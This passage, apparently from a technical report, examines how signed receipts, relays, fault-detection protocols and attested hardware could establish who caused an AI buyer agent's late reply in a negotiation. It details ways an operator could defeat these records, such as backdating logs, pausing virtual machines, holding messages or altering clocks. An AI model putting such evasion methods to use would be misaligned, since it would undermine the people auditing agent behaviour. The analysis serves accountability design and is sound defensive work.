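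The proxy might still misclassify the error in the running example. It treats certain standard error codes as rejections and other server errors as calls that ran and failed. If the inventory tool uses its own code for an exceeded quota, the receipt could show that the lookup ran when the tool had refused to start it. Maxwell also isn't designed to defend against a tool that deliberately misreports what it did.

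Farley's format, Acta, typically relies on a proxy too, but its main receipt records whether the operator's policy permitted a call, as `allow`, `deny`, `rate_limit` or `require_approval`. In the running case, the decision would be `allow`, because the limit belonged to the inventory tool. A second receipt, created after the call, could record its duration as 6,000 milliseconds. A `rate_limit` decision would mean the operator's policy had stopped the lookup, which would make the delay operator-caused, and `require_approval` would mean the call had to wait for a person. The distinction is useful because an operator might describe any of these delays to the seller as "a rate limit" or "a system delay".

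An Acta receipt can also include a hash of the policy files in force at the time. If the operator later shows the seller a policy file with a higher quota than the one it used, the hash won't match. Farley stresses that an `allow` receipt on its own proves only that the policy permitted the call, not that the tool ran.

A proxy protects the receipts from the model and from faulty agent software. But the operator controls the proxy and its key, so the seller still has to trust the operator. Keeping the key in protected hardware can make it harder to steal or misuse.

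### Receipts signed by the tool

If another company runs the tool, its signature gives the seller a second source. One example is x402, a protocol for paying for web requests. Its *Signed Offers & Receipts* explains that a server can sign its payment terms when it asks for payment, and a receipt when it delivers the result. The receipt contains the service's address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but no duration. The documented receipts accompany successful responses (code 200), and the documentation describes no signature for a rate-limit error. In the running case, the successful retry could produce a receipt dated 16:59:00, while the failed first attempt would produce nothing.

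Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a more general protocol called Sello, in which every service signs what it observed:

1. The agent calls a service and presents a signed authorization token, which contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service does the work or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of `success`, `error` or `denied`.
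4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs the encrypted version and submits it to a transparency log.
5. The owner finds the receipts with a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt without the service's key. But Figuera designed Sello for an owner who doesn't trust the company running the agent. In a dispute with a seller, the agent's owner is the buyer, and only the buyer can decrypt the receipts, so it could show the helpful ones and withhold the rest. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well. The same approach could work for the seller or an arbitrator, but nobody has implemented it for Sello.

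Sello's receipt has no latency field either, but a service can add its own fields to record when the request arrived, which limit the account had exceeded and how long the agent had to wait before retrying.

Figuera compares eight systems and lists Sello as the only one in which the receiving service signs. But Figuera also describes Signet, an open-source project in the comparison, as having the tool server sign its responses with its own key, so Sello is less unusual in this respect than the comparison suggests.

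### Why Sello uses the log's clock

A service can put any time in a receipt, so someone who steals its key can backdate false receipts. Suppose a thief takes the inventory tool's key at 18:00, the tool's owner revokes it at 19:00, and the thief signs a false receipt at 19:30 but dates it 16:58:26. Sello rejects the receipt because the log added it at 19:30, after the revocation. Software that checked the receipt's own date instead would accept it. Sello would still accept a false receipt that the thief got into the log before the revocation, for example at 18:30.

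The log's time would also make it harder for a tool's owner to help the buyer by backdating a receipt. The owner could sign a receipt dated 16:58:26 after the dispute had begun, but the log would show that it arrived hours later. A late entry can be innocent, though, because Sello lets a service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. The log's time therefore proves only that the receipt existed by then, not when the call was made.

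A log can also leave out receipts. If it holds twenty matching receipts and returns only ten, all ten will still pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, submitting receipts to several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, but Sello's first version requires none of these. Figuera also concedes that Sello can't detect from a single receipt that a service has colluded with the operator, although receipts from other services involved in the same action might contradict that receipt.

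### What receipts cost and who uses them

When Figuera tested Sello on an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The signed and encrypted receipt was 467 bytes. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so it left out the time to send receipts over a network and add them to a public log. It also didn't test whether receipts help anyone resolve a dispute. Still, half a millisecond is negligible next to a 4-second lookup, so processing time probably isn't what keeps services from signing.

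Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Figuera says Sello has zero adoption in 2026 because services have no reason to issue receipts. Laws might require receipts, payment systems might make them a condition of payment, or customers might pay more for services that provide them.

The other formats have had more use, but mostly on the operator's side. According to XAIP's project page, there are about 1,500 receipts from calls to 10 tool servers, and most come from the format's author. Farley lists 11 implementations of Acta, which together have more than 10,000 downloads a month. Four of them don't create receipts: a checking tool, a Microsoft toolkit that reads them, an Amazon policy engine and the Rekor log. Downloads don't show how many real tool calls the software signs. Sahu reports that commercial software for macOS uses Agent Action Receipts.

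### Which signatures would help the seller

| Signer | Examples | What the signer can observe | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software, or a program beside it | XAIP, Agent Action Receipts, Basu | The whole call and the waits between attempts | The operator's own account, which it can't change once an outsider holds the hash |
| A proxy run by the operator | Acta, Maxwell | Messages between the agent and the tool | Still the operator's account, but harder for the model or faulty agent software to falsify |
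| The calling party | XAIP's optional second signature | The task and perhaps its result | Little, if the caller and the operator are the same company |
| The tool that received the call | Sello, x402 | When requests arrived and how the tool answered | Independent evidence, if another company runs the tool |

The most useful evidence about the 36 extra seconds at the inventory tool would be the tool's signed record of both requests. It should show when they arrived, why the tool rejected the first one and how long a wait it specified, so that the seller could work out how much of the 30-second wait came from the operator's retry rule. The record wouldn't cover what happened inside the operator's system between the requests, so the seller would still need the operator's trace to explain any extra wait.

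If the buyer runs its own inventory tool, the tool's signature is just another signature from the buyer. A software supplier's signature would be better evidence, though the supplier may be reluctant to contradict a paying customer.

The tool's receipts don't cover the 55 extra seconds of writing. For those, the seller would want a receipt from the model provider with the start and end times of the second model call, the number of tokens and a hash of the complete prompt. The seller would still have to trust the provider's token count, but the hash would let the seller check that the prompt the operator hands over for re-running the call is the one the model received.

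## Can anyone prove that a reply was withheld and not lost?

If the buyer's reply had never arrived, the seller would know at 17:00:00 only that it had sent an offer and received nothing. The offer might have been lost, the agent might still be working, the reply might have been lost on the way back, or the operator might have decided not to send one. Receipts don't directly show which of these happened, because a reply that was never sent has no signature to check.

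### Silent or slow

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) considered programs that must agree on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to complete a database transaction. In their model, every message eventually arrives, but nothing limits how long delivery takes or how slowly a program runs. The programs also have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use timeouts.

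Under these conditions, one program can't tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. Fischer and colleagues proved that no method of reaching agreement is then guaranteed to finish if even one program may stop without warning. They showed that at least one starting position leaves both decisions possible, and that delaying certain messages can keep both possible forever.

They also stressed that such problems can be solved in practice with realistic assumptions about timing. One way is to set a deadline, so that at 17:00:00 the seller can treat its offer as expired, whatever the reason for the silence. The seller then knows what to do next, but still not why there was no reply, because an agent that crashed at 16:58:30 and one that needs nine more seconds look the same at 17:00:00.

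### Exposed or only suspected

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that treats a silent computer differently from one that sends a wrong message. It is meant for networks of computers, called nodes, whose owners may not trust each other. Each node has a signing key and several witnesses, which are other nodes that check its behavior:

1. When a node sends a message, it adds the message to its own hash-chained log and attaches a signature that commits it to the log so far.
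2. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signature of the same kind.
3. The nodes pass these signatures on to the signer's witnesses, who regularly request the log and check that it forms a single chain that matches them all.
4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs to a reference copy of the node's program and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

The paper illustrates this with a server that has 10 units of storage to lend, which isn't enough to grant 8 units to one client and 5 to another at the same time. If the server signs both grants anyway, each looks correct to the client that receives it, but together they prove that the server broke the rules. The server is then "exposed", and anyone can check the evidence.

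If the server ignores a request, there is no proof that it withheld the reply. The client gives its request to the server's witnesses, who forward it to the server. If the server still doesn't respond, it becomes "suspected", and other nodes can refuse to deal with it. The suspicion ends as soon as the server acknowledges the request.

Haeberlen and colleagues made this distinction because lost packets or slow processing can make an honest node look as if it is ignoring a message. If silence were enough for exposure, a bad connection could expose an honest node. The drawback is that lateness alone does not keep a node under suspicion. A buyer's agent that acknowledged the offer at 17:00:09 would no longer be suspected, even though the offer had expired.

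PeerReview also can't expose conduct that defeats a protocol's purpose without breaking its rules. In a shared storage system that lets users choose how much space to contribute, a user who contributes nothing has broken no rule. If the rules set a minimum, PeerReview can expose anyone who refuses to provide it. Most negotiations don't require a reply. The seller's offer expires after 120 seconds, but nothing obliges the buyer to answer, so PeerReview couldn't expose a buyer that deliberately let it lapse.

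### Why silence is harder to prove

*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) analyzes which faults any fault detection system can detect. A commission fault is sending messages that a correct node would not send, and an omission fault is failing to send a message that was due. Signed messages are enough to prove a commission fault. To prove an omission fault, observers would also have to know that a message was never sent, and the missing message could always arrive later.

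Omissions also take more work to detect. In a network of ten nodes with up to five faulty nodes, the honest nodes may have to send 7 messages for each original message to detect commission faults, and 19 to detect omissions as well. If all the honest nodes must also agree on whom they suspect, the number rises to 81.

These results assume that delays have no known limit. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if transmission and processing times have known limits, observers can establish an omission in finite time.

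Even then, somebody has to confirm that the message didn't arrive. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the protocols that blockchains use to agree on a list of transactions. When a transaction isn't confirmed in time, the nodes report whose messages they failed to receive. Suppose most nodes are honest and the network works properly more than half the time. In a period when the network works, the honest majority receives every honest node's messages, so no majority blames an honest node. If a majority blames the same node in more than half of the periods, the network must have been working in at least one of them, so that node must be dishonest.

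This simple rule doesn't always identify someone, so the paper adds a way to select the most informative periods. It also proves that, for the standard kinds of protocol it considers, nobody can be reliably held responsible if the network fails half the time or half the nodes are dishonest.

The theorem's reasoning about dishonest nodes also applies to negotiations, though the theorem itself doesn't cover them. In a negotiation between two parties, one liar is half of the participants. If the seller's word that nothing arrived were enough to convict the buyer, a dishonest seller could convict an honest buyer, so someone else has to observe the messages. Lewis-Pye and colleagues also consider it plausible to assess the network over tens of hours, which gives the method many more periods to compare than a single two-minute offer would.

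### AudIt: reports from both sides of a handoff

A party that carries messages can be such an observer. *Loss and Delay Accountability for the Internet* (Argyraki, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed that internet providers report how much traffic entered and left their networks, and when. The proposed system, AudIt, compares the reports from either side of each handoff.

Suppose network X hands a batch of packets to network Y. X reports that it delivered n_X packets at an average time t_X, and Y reports that it received n_Y packets at an average time t_Y. The two networks have agreed that the link between them should take at most τ seconds. Their reports are consistent if:

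- n_Y = n_X
- t_Y − t_X ≤ τ

Suppose Y holds the packets for a while and wants to blame X for the delay. X delivered them at time t and reports this correctly. To shift δ seconds of delay onto X beyond what the link allows, Y has to report that they arrived at t + τ + δ. The reports then differ by τ + δ, which is more than τ, so they are inconsistent. The same happens if X tries to blame Y by claiming to have delivered the packets earlier than it did.

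The idea behind the paper's Lemma 4.1 is that if a network reports correctly on a batch of traffic, no neighbor can blame it for loss or average delay in that batch without making the reports inconsistent. A network that doesn't report lacks this protection, so networks have a reason to report.

The limit τ also determines how large a lie can go unnoticed. If the link takes 0.2 seconds and τ is 1 second, Y can claim that the packets arrived 0.8 seconds later than they did. That hardly matters for a deadline missed by nine seconds, but a τ of 15 seconds would make the check useless.

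An operator can also lie about individual times without changing the average. Suppose a company that relays messages between the buyer and seller reports only the average handoff time for 11 messages. The buyer's operator could claim that it sent one reply 10 seconds earlier than it did and the other 10 messages one second later, and the average would stay the same. AudIt uses averages because providers handle enormous numbers of packets, but a negotiation involves few messages, so a relay can report on each one separately.

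### A relay that contradicts the operator

In the running case, the reply leaves the operator at 17:00:09 and reaches the seller at 17:00:10. Suppose it passes through a relay run by another company, that each link should take at most one second, and that everyone's clocks agree. The operator falsely reports that it sent the reply at 16:59:59. The relay and the seller report what they observed:

| Handoff | Sender's report | Recipient's report | Difference | Consistent? |
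|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to relay | 16:59:59 | 17:00:09 | 10 s | No |
| Relay to seller | 17:00:10 | 17:00:10 | 0 s | Yes |

Without the relay's report, the apparent 11-second delay could have arisen anywhere between the operator and the seller, or the seller might have lied about when the reply arrived. The report shows that the unexplained delay occurred before 17:00:09, on the operator's side of the relay.

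It can't narrow the blame further, because three different histories would produce the same table:

- The operator sent the reply at 17:00:09 and backdated its report.
- The operator sent it at 16:59:59, and the relay held it for 10 seconds and reported a false arrival time.
- Both reported honestly, and the link between them took 10 seconds.

Signatures don't help here, because each company can sign its own version of events. In AudIt, an investigator who finds an inconsistency asks both networks for signed statements and sends each one the other's. A network that then changes its account reveals that it is at fault. If neither does, the two networks have to examine the link and settle the dispute themselves.

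*Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements* (Argyraki, Maniatis and Singla, 2010), a later paper on a system similar to AudIt, points out that outsiders can't tell which of two neighbors is lying, but a wrongly blamed neighbor can, once the two have ruled out a fault in the link. AudIt relies on this to deter lying, because a provider that lies risks its business relationship with the neighbor it blames. An operator might care much less about upsetting a relay that it can easily replace.

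The relay could also help the operator by confirming the false time of 16:59:59. It would then have to explain why the seller didn't get the reply until 17:00:10. It could accept the blame for the 11-second delay, or contradict the seller by claiming that it delivered the reply earlier. According to the 2010 paper, this discourages collusion between internet providers, provided that everyone on the path reports. The deterrent is weaker in a negotiation, because a relay that accepts the blame gives the operator the technical excuse it wants, and the operator may be willing to pay for it. The seller should therefore help choose the relay, and the relay should face a penalty for delivering late.

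The link may also contain more than a cable. Argyraki and colleagues say that if traffic passes through active equipment at an exchange point, that equipment should report too, or the networks on either side can blame their faults on it. The same applies to a gateway between the operator and the relay. Each additional reporter shortens the part of the path where the fault could lie, but when two reports disagree, either party or the link between them could still be at fault.

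### When the reply never arrives

For a missing reply, message counts matter more than timestamps. If the operator reports one message sent and the relay reports none received, the reply was lost between them or one of them is lying. If both report one message and the seller reports none, the problem lies between the relay and the seller. If the operator and the relay both report none, they agree that no reply was sent, but the counts don't show why.

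Numbering messages helps detect missing ones. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) note in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating groups of AI agents, that tamper-evident logs can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that the log is complete. Their design places recorders outside the agents' control and numbers the entries on each channel in order. If entry 8 follows entry 6, entry 7 is missing.

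As with a hash chain, a missing final entry would go unnoticed until the next entry arrived, and a reply that the agent never wrote would leave no gap. The method also doesn't cover channels without a recorder. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that one organization's records can't defeat a dishonest recorder. At best, its records will conflict with another organization's.

PeerReview's replay could help investigate a more specific suspicion, that the model finished a reply and the operator's software never sent it, but replay alone wouldn't show this. The model's answer would count as an outside input, as in the replays that reproduce timing, and PeerReview generally can't check whether a node records such inputs truthfully. The operator could falsely log that the model had asked to wait, and the replay would match the log.

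A signed record from the model provider would make that lie riskier. Suppose the record contains the hash of a complete acceptance that the model finished at 17:00:06. If the operator's log contains a different answer, it conflicts with the provider's record. If the log contains the acceptance, the reference program should produce a message to the seller, and the missing message is a discrepancy.

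This is the closest the records come to proving that a reply was withheld. They would show that a finished reply existed and that the operator's software didn't send it. But a crash at 17:00:06 could leave the same records, so they wouldn't show that anyone held the reply back on purpose.

### Rules that make silence a breach

If the rules require a message by a fixed time, the seller no longer has to prove why it is missing. Older standards for software agents came close to such a rule. The 2002 *FIPA ACL Message Structure Specification*, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, includes a "reply-by" field. *Agent Communication* explains that this field gives the latest time by which the sender would like a reply. The field doesn't oblige the recipient to answer.

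The buyer and seller could agree on stricter rules before they start negotiating:

- The buyer's software signs an acknowledgement within 5 seconds of receiving an offer, and includes the offer's hash.
- It sends the relay a signed sign of life every 20 seconds until it replies.
- By 16:59:50, according to the relay's clock, the relay must have either a reply or a signed "no reply yet".

The last rule is based on when the message arrives, so the parties don't have to establish when the operator sent it. But a network failure can then put an honest operator in breach. The operator can reduce that risk by sending early or using a second relay.

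| What the relay has by 16:59:50 | What it shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the buyer | No acknowledgement reached the relay | A lost offer or acknowledgement, a failed system, or a decision to ignore the offer |
| An acknowledgement, then silence | The buyer's software received the offer | A crash, a network failure, or someone switching the software off |
| An acknowledgement and every sign of life, but no final message | The software that sends signs of life was running and could reach the relay | A fault elsewhere in the agent, or a decision not to answer |
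| A signed "no reply yet" | The buyer has followed the rules so far | A slow tool, a long answer, or a finished reply that someone is holding back |

In the first case, the seller shouldn't accuse the buyer of a breach until it knows the offer arrived. It could use PeerReview's method and resend the offer through witnesses, but it would have to do so within the 120 seconds available.

In the running case, the software would send "no reply yet" at 16:59:50, while the model was still writing. The statement would be true, and the seller would know that the connection worked and that an answer might be coming. The seller could then extend the deadline if it wanted the deal. But an operator that was stalling could send the same statement.

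Signs of life would be more informative if they also named the current step. At 16:58:40, the software would have to report that it was waiting to retry the inventory lookup. The operator would thus commit to that explanation before knowing which excuse it might need, and the tool's records could later contradict it.

The messages also have to be fresh, or the operator could prepare them in advance. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents attach evidence to their claims, and the recipient grades each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven. In a test with 712 false messages, the protocol accepted 10, all of which relied on outdated evidence. To keep old signs of life from being accepted, the relay could issue a new random number every few seconds and require the buyer's software to include it in each one.

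The operator also needs protection from the relay, since a dishonest relay could discard a reply that arrived on time and report that nothing came. Registered e-mail offers a model. A European standard published in Slovenia as *SIST EN 319 532-4* (2024) provides for signed and timestamped evidence when a service accepts or rejects a message, when a relay accepts, rejects or fails to pass it on, and when the message is handed over. If the relay signed an acceptance at 16:59:40 and later signed a statement that it had received nothing by 16:59:50, the operator could use the two contradictory statements to prove that the relay had lied. If the relay refused to sign an acceptance, the operator would still have time to try another route.

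An investigator could check most of these rules from the signed messages alone. For messages between companies' agents, *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a saved bundle of evidence against a chosen set of rules, without reconstructing how the agent made its decision. That makes a breach easier to establish, but the evidence can't show whether the agent failed or its operator chose to stay silent.

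The rules can also let the buyer delay forever without a breach if they don't limit how often it may send "no reply yet". Allowing only one 30-second extension would close that gap, just as requiring a minimum contribution does in PeerReview's storage example.

Some systems penalize silence without first finding its cause. The Ethereum blockchain has an "inactivity leak", which gradually reduces the stake (the money a node has deposited) of nodes that don't participate during a long disruption. Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe it as a heuristic without a formal specification. It lets the remaining nodes eventually resume work, but a node loses money whether its owner switched it off or its connection failed.

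## What does attested hardware add?

The buyer's operator controls the software that writes its traces, receipts and signs of life, so the operator can sign a record of a rate-limit error that never happened. Hash chains and external timestamps make records harder to change later, but they don't show that the records were true when written. Some processors can help by letting the operator prove which program holds the signing key.

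These processors have a trusted execution environment, an area where code runs shielded from the machine's owner. They also support attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running there. Customers usually use these features to rent a computer without having to trust the company that owns it. In the running case, the seller would use them so that it doesn't need to trust the buyer's operator.

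### From a chip's signature to a trusted log

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the IETF's general architecture for attestation and name the parties involved:

| Role | Job | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The buyer's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurement | The publisher of the logging software |
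| Verifier | Checks the evidence | An independent service, or the seller |
| Relying party | Decides what to trust | The seller |

To make a log trustworthy, they could work together like this:

1. The server loads the agent's software into the protected area, and the hardware computes a hash of the code, called a measurement.
2. The software creates a signing key inside the protected area. The secret half never leaves it.
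3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The hardware puts the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the software's public key into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key that the chip's maker has certified.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
6. The seller accepts log entries only if the software's key signed them.

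If the operator changed the logging code to record 36 seconds instead of 6, the measurement would change and step 5 would fail. A successful check is evidence that unmodified logging code held the signing key. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar scheme by altering the code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in 100, and verification detected every change.

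The seller also needs to know what the measured code does, because unmodified code can still keep a poor log, for example one that leaves out failed attempts. If the code is public, the seller can read it, compile it and compute the expected measurement, but if it is secret, the seller has to rely on an auditor.

The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than the signature. The code's measurement, for example, usually dates from when the software started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the system was launched with approved software. If someone later exploited a bug in that software, the measurement would stay the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes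 also attesting an agent's observed actions by checking them against constraints derived from its authorized job.

Attestation reports are reliable only while the attestation key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a report for code that never ran. Physical attacks published in 2025 extracted some of these keys, and Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access. The seller should therefore trust a server in the operator's own office less than one at an independent data center.

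### What the protection costs in speed

Intel's SGX protects a single program or part of one. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an operator can more easily move an existing agent into it. But a virtual machine contains more code to trust and audit, as Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) note in *TriHaRd*. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 extend the protection to the graphics processors that run language models. Google Cloud supports H100s in virtual machines protected by TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

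The experiment by Jin and colleagues is the closest to the running case. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a protected area at Amazon, while the model, GPT-5.1, stayed with its outside provider. They wanted to prove that a safety filter had checked each response. The average response time rose by 25% in one test (from 1.93 to 2.41 seconds) and by 38% in another (from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds). These percentages are rough because individual response times varied widely. Creating an attestation took another 0.1 seconds. The researchers attribute the slowdown to encryption and network proxies, so it probably wouldn't grow in proportion to the length of the remote model's answer. The protected server cost 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

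*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that also protects the model. It runs agents on AMD SEV-SNP and a small Llama model on an H100. Omega keeps a tamper-evident log of model calls, tool calls and messages, and returns the relevant part with each result. On web tasks, a turn took an average of 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way to separate programs. The prototype lacked some of the planned isolation, which the researchers estimated would add at most 0.03% overhead.

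Those figures exclude the time needed to measure the software. Attesting Omega's platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Together, these would take up about a fifth of the seller's 120-second offer. Omega can reuse most of these results, so the parties could finish these attestations before negotiating. Attesting each input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

On newer chips, the slowdown depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested B200s with Intel TDX and found that the protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% in a well-configured system, but by 30–40% with standard software. They found that the chips calculate about as fast as before, but sending each instruction to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. Well-configured software adds less delay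 because it bundles the many small instructions that standard software sends separately for every token. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

If the whole penalty fell on writing speed, the 60 seconds of writing in the running case would become 62 seconds at a 3% loss and 92 seconds at a 35% loss. A provider that turned on the protection without adjusting its software could delay a reply by half a minute. An investigator should therefore judge whether a turn was unusually slow by comparing it with other turns that had the same protection.

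### A pause that looks like slow execution

The protection covers what the code does, but the machine's owner still decides when it runs. The owner does this through the host, the software that manages the virtual machines. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, explain that the host keeps full control over a protected machine's processor time and network bandwidth and can withhold them at any time. They therefore exclude such denial of service from the threats that Linux tries to prevent. Bodea and colleagues also assume that an attacker can delay an agent. Their formal proof shows that a verified result came from the right software, but not that the result will arrive.

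Suppose the buyer's operator owns the server, and the model finishes an acceptance at 16:59:40, in time for the deadline. The operator could still make the reply late in two ways without touching the protected code:

- **Pausing the virtual machine.** After a 25-second pause, the software continues where it stopped. With a reliable clock, the log shows a sending step of 28 seconds instead of 3, which looks like slow software.
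- **Holding the message.** The software keeps running and sends the encrypted reply at 16:59:43, but the host doesn't pass it to the network until 17:00:09. The log correctly shows that the software sent the reply before the deadline.

Attestation could make a delay on the operator's own machine harder to expose, because the seller would have good reason to believe the log and might blame the network instead. The host could also make a model call look slow by holding the model provider's answer before delivering it to the agent. The provider's record of when it finished the answer could reveal this.

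A long wait can also have a technical cause. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using records of real demand from Microsoft's cloud. When each agent had its own protected virtual machine, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, but the longest 1% of delays exceeded 38 seconds. These machines take about 18 seconds to start, so an agent that isn't already running can be late even if nobody interferes.

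The protected software could provide some evidence of a pause by recording the time every tenth of a second. These records would stop if the host paused the whole virtual machine, but continue if the agent was only waiting for a slow tool. However, an overloaded server could also interrupt the records, and a held message wouldn't affect them.

If a cloud company owns the server, the operator can't hold messages at the host without that company's help. The operator may still be able to pause its virtual machine through the company's controls, but the company could have an independent record of the command.

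### Where protected code gets the time

A pause shows up in the log only if the clock keeps running during it. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many trusted execution environments, the only clock is outside the protected area. The first version of Intel SGX, for example, had to get the time from the operating system, so a dishonest owner could supply a false one. Later versions can read the processor's time counter directly, but a malicious operating system can still interrupt the code at any time, as *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) points out. The owner can change the counter during the interruption. To hide a 25-second pause, the owner could set the counter back to roughly its value when the pause began.

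The code could instead ask an outside time server that signs its answers. The owner can't forge an answer but can delay it. Let T₁ be the time when the request leaves, T₂ when it reaches the server, T₃ when the answer leaves and T₄ when it comes back. The server's clock supplies T₂ and T₃, and the local clock supplies the other two. The usual estimate of the correction to the local clock is:

θ = (T₂ − T₁ + T₃ − T₄)/2

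The formula assumes both trips take equally long. If the owner holds the answer for 20 seconds, T₄ rises by 20 and θ falls by 10. The code then turns its clock back 10 seconds, so a reply that leaves at 17:00:09 is stamped 16:59:59. The error can't exceed half the time the two messages spent in transit, so the code could reject any exchange that took more than, say, one second. But to measure the transit time, it needs a counter the owner can't alter.

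Researchers have tried to solve this by having several protected machines check one another. In an earlier system, Triad, the machines adopted the fastest clock in the group, so one compromised machine could push all the others' clocks ahead. Its replacement, TriHaRd, by Bettinger and colleagues, lets machines compare clocks but not copy them. After an interruption, a machine can't supply the time again until its clock matches enough others and has passed its latest check against a time server. This works as long as fewer than half the machines are compromised, and it keeps drift within 15 microseconds per second, or about 2 milliseconds over the buyer's 129-second turn.

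TriHaRd assumes an attacker who wants to falsify the time while keeping the clock service available. An operator that only wants its agent to stay silent needs to do neither. It can keep interrupting the code, and the clock will correctly stop giving the time.

Newer chips protect the counter itself. In an Intel TDX virtual machine, the counter never runs backward, though it may not match real time until the software consults an authenticated time server (Kleen and Reshetova, *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*). AMD's similar feature, Secure TSC, stops a malicious host from making time appear to run backward or absurdly fast, according to Dadhania (2023, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*). In January 2025, Linux adopted a change that shuts down a virtual machine using Secure TSC if the host intercepts its clock readings (Dadhania, 2025, *x86/sev*).

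Even a protected counter needs correct calibration. A later Linux fix by Dadhania dealt with an error in Secure TSC's reported speed, typically about 0.2%. Without correction, the error adds up to a quarter of a second over the buyer's turn, but nearly three minutes over a day. An uncorrected clock could therefore measure the length of the turn well enough and still give the wrong time for the reply.

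Asad and Grunseid report that the confidential mode on NVIDIA's graphics processors disables detailed profiling and restricts fine-grained timers, because they could leak secrets. An investigator could still time the whole model call, but would have less evidence of what the chip was doing during it.

### The late turn on attested hardware

If the buyer's agent software had run in a protected virtual machine with a reliable clock, the operator could not have written a false rate-limit error into the log. The operator might instead set up a fake inventory tool that returned one. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest that the measured code accept only an encrypted connection to a server with a particular certificate. If another company runs the real tool, the operator can't imitate it without that company's key.

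The attestation should also cover the operator's instructions and settings. In Jin and colleagues' system, the operator loads its private agent after the hardware has measured the code, so an instruction to stall wouldn't change the measurement. Omega's attestation covers the agent, its prompts and its policy. A hash would be enough, as with Acta's policy files, so the operator could keep its prompt and retry settings private until a dispute.

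| Part of the turn | What attested agent software could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Failed lookup, 6 s | The real tool returned a rate-limit error | What used up the quota, and whether the host delayed the messages |
| Wait, 30 s | The tool's requested wait and the retry rule that the software followed | Why the operator chose that rule, and whether the host paused the software |
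| Second model call, 66 s | The prompt sent, the answer received and the token count the provider reported | Queues at the provider, the true count of hidden tokens, and which model ran |
| Sending, 3 s | When the software released the reply | Any delay between the software and the network |

The seller would also need an attestation from the provider to check the remote model. Measured software on the provider's servers could count the tokens and sign the total, so the provider couldn't blame a long answer for a delay caused by a slow server. The provider's host could still hold the request before the model started or limit the model's computing power.

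If an independent company runs the inventory tool, that company's signed log may be enough. Attestation would add more if the buyer runs the tool, because the seller could check that unmodified software had applied the rate limit. But the software would enforce whatever limit the buyer had set.

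## Can a real failure still be someone's choice?

Attested software could prove that the inventory tool returned a rate-limit error. The seller could still object that the reply would have been late anyway, or that the buyer chose the quota that made the error likely.

### Two causes, or none

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test to decide whether one event caused another. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains that, under this test, A causes B if B would not have happened without A. In the running case, the reply would have met the 120-second limit if the rate-limit error had not occurred (93 seconds) or if the answer had been of ordinary length (74 seconds). The error and the long answer therefore each caused the lateness.

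The test breaks down when either delay would have been enough. Suppose the error had added 96 seconds instead of 36, and the long answer 100 instead of 55:

| What goes wrong | Running case | Changed case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 s | 38 s |
| Rate-limit error only | 74 s | 134 s |
| Long answer only | 93 s | 138 s |
| Both | 129 s | 234 s |

In the changed case, removing only one of the delays still leaves the reply late, so by the but-for test neither caused the lateness. An operator could exploit this. If the seller complained about the long answer, the operator could truthfully say that the tool's failure would have made the reply late anyway. If the seller complained about the tool, the operator could say the same about the long answer.

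### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

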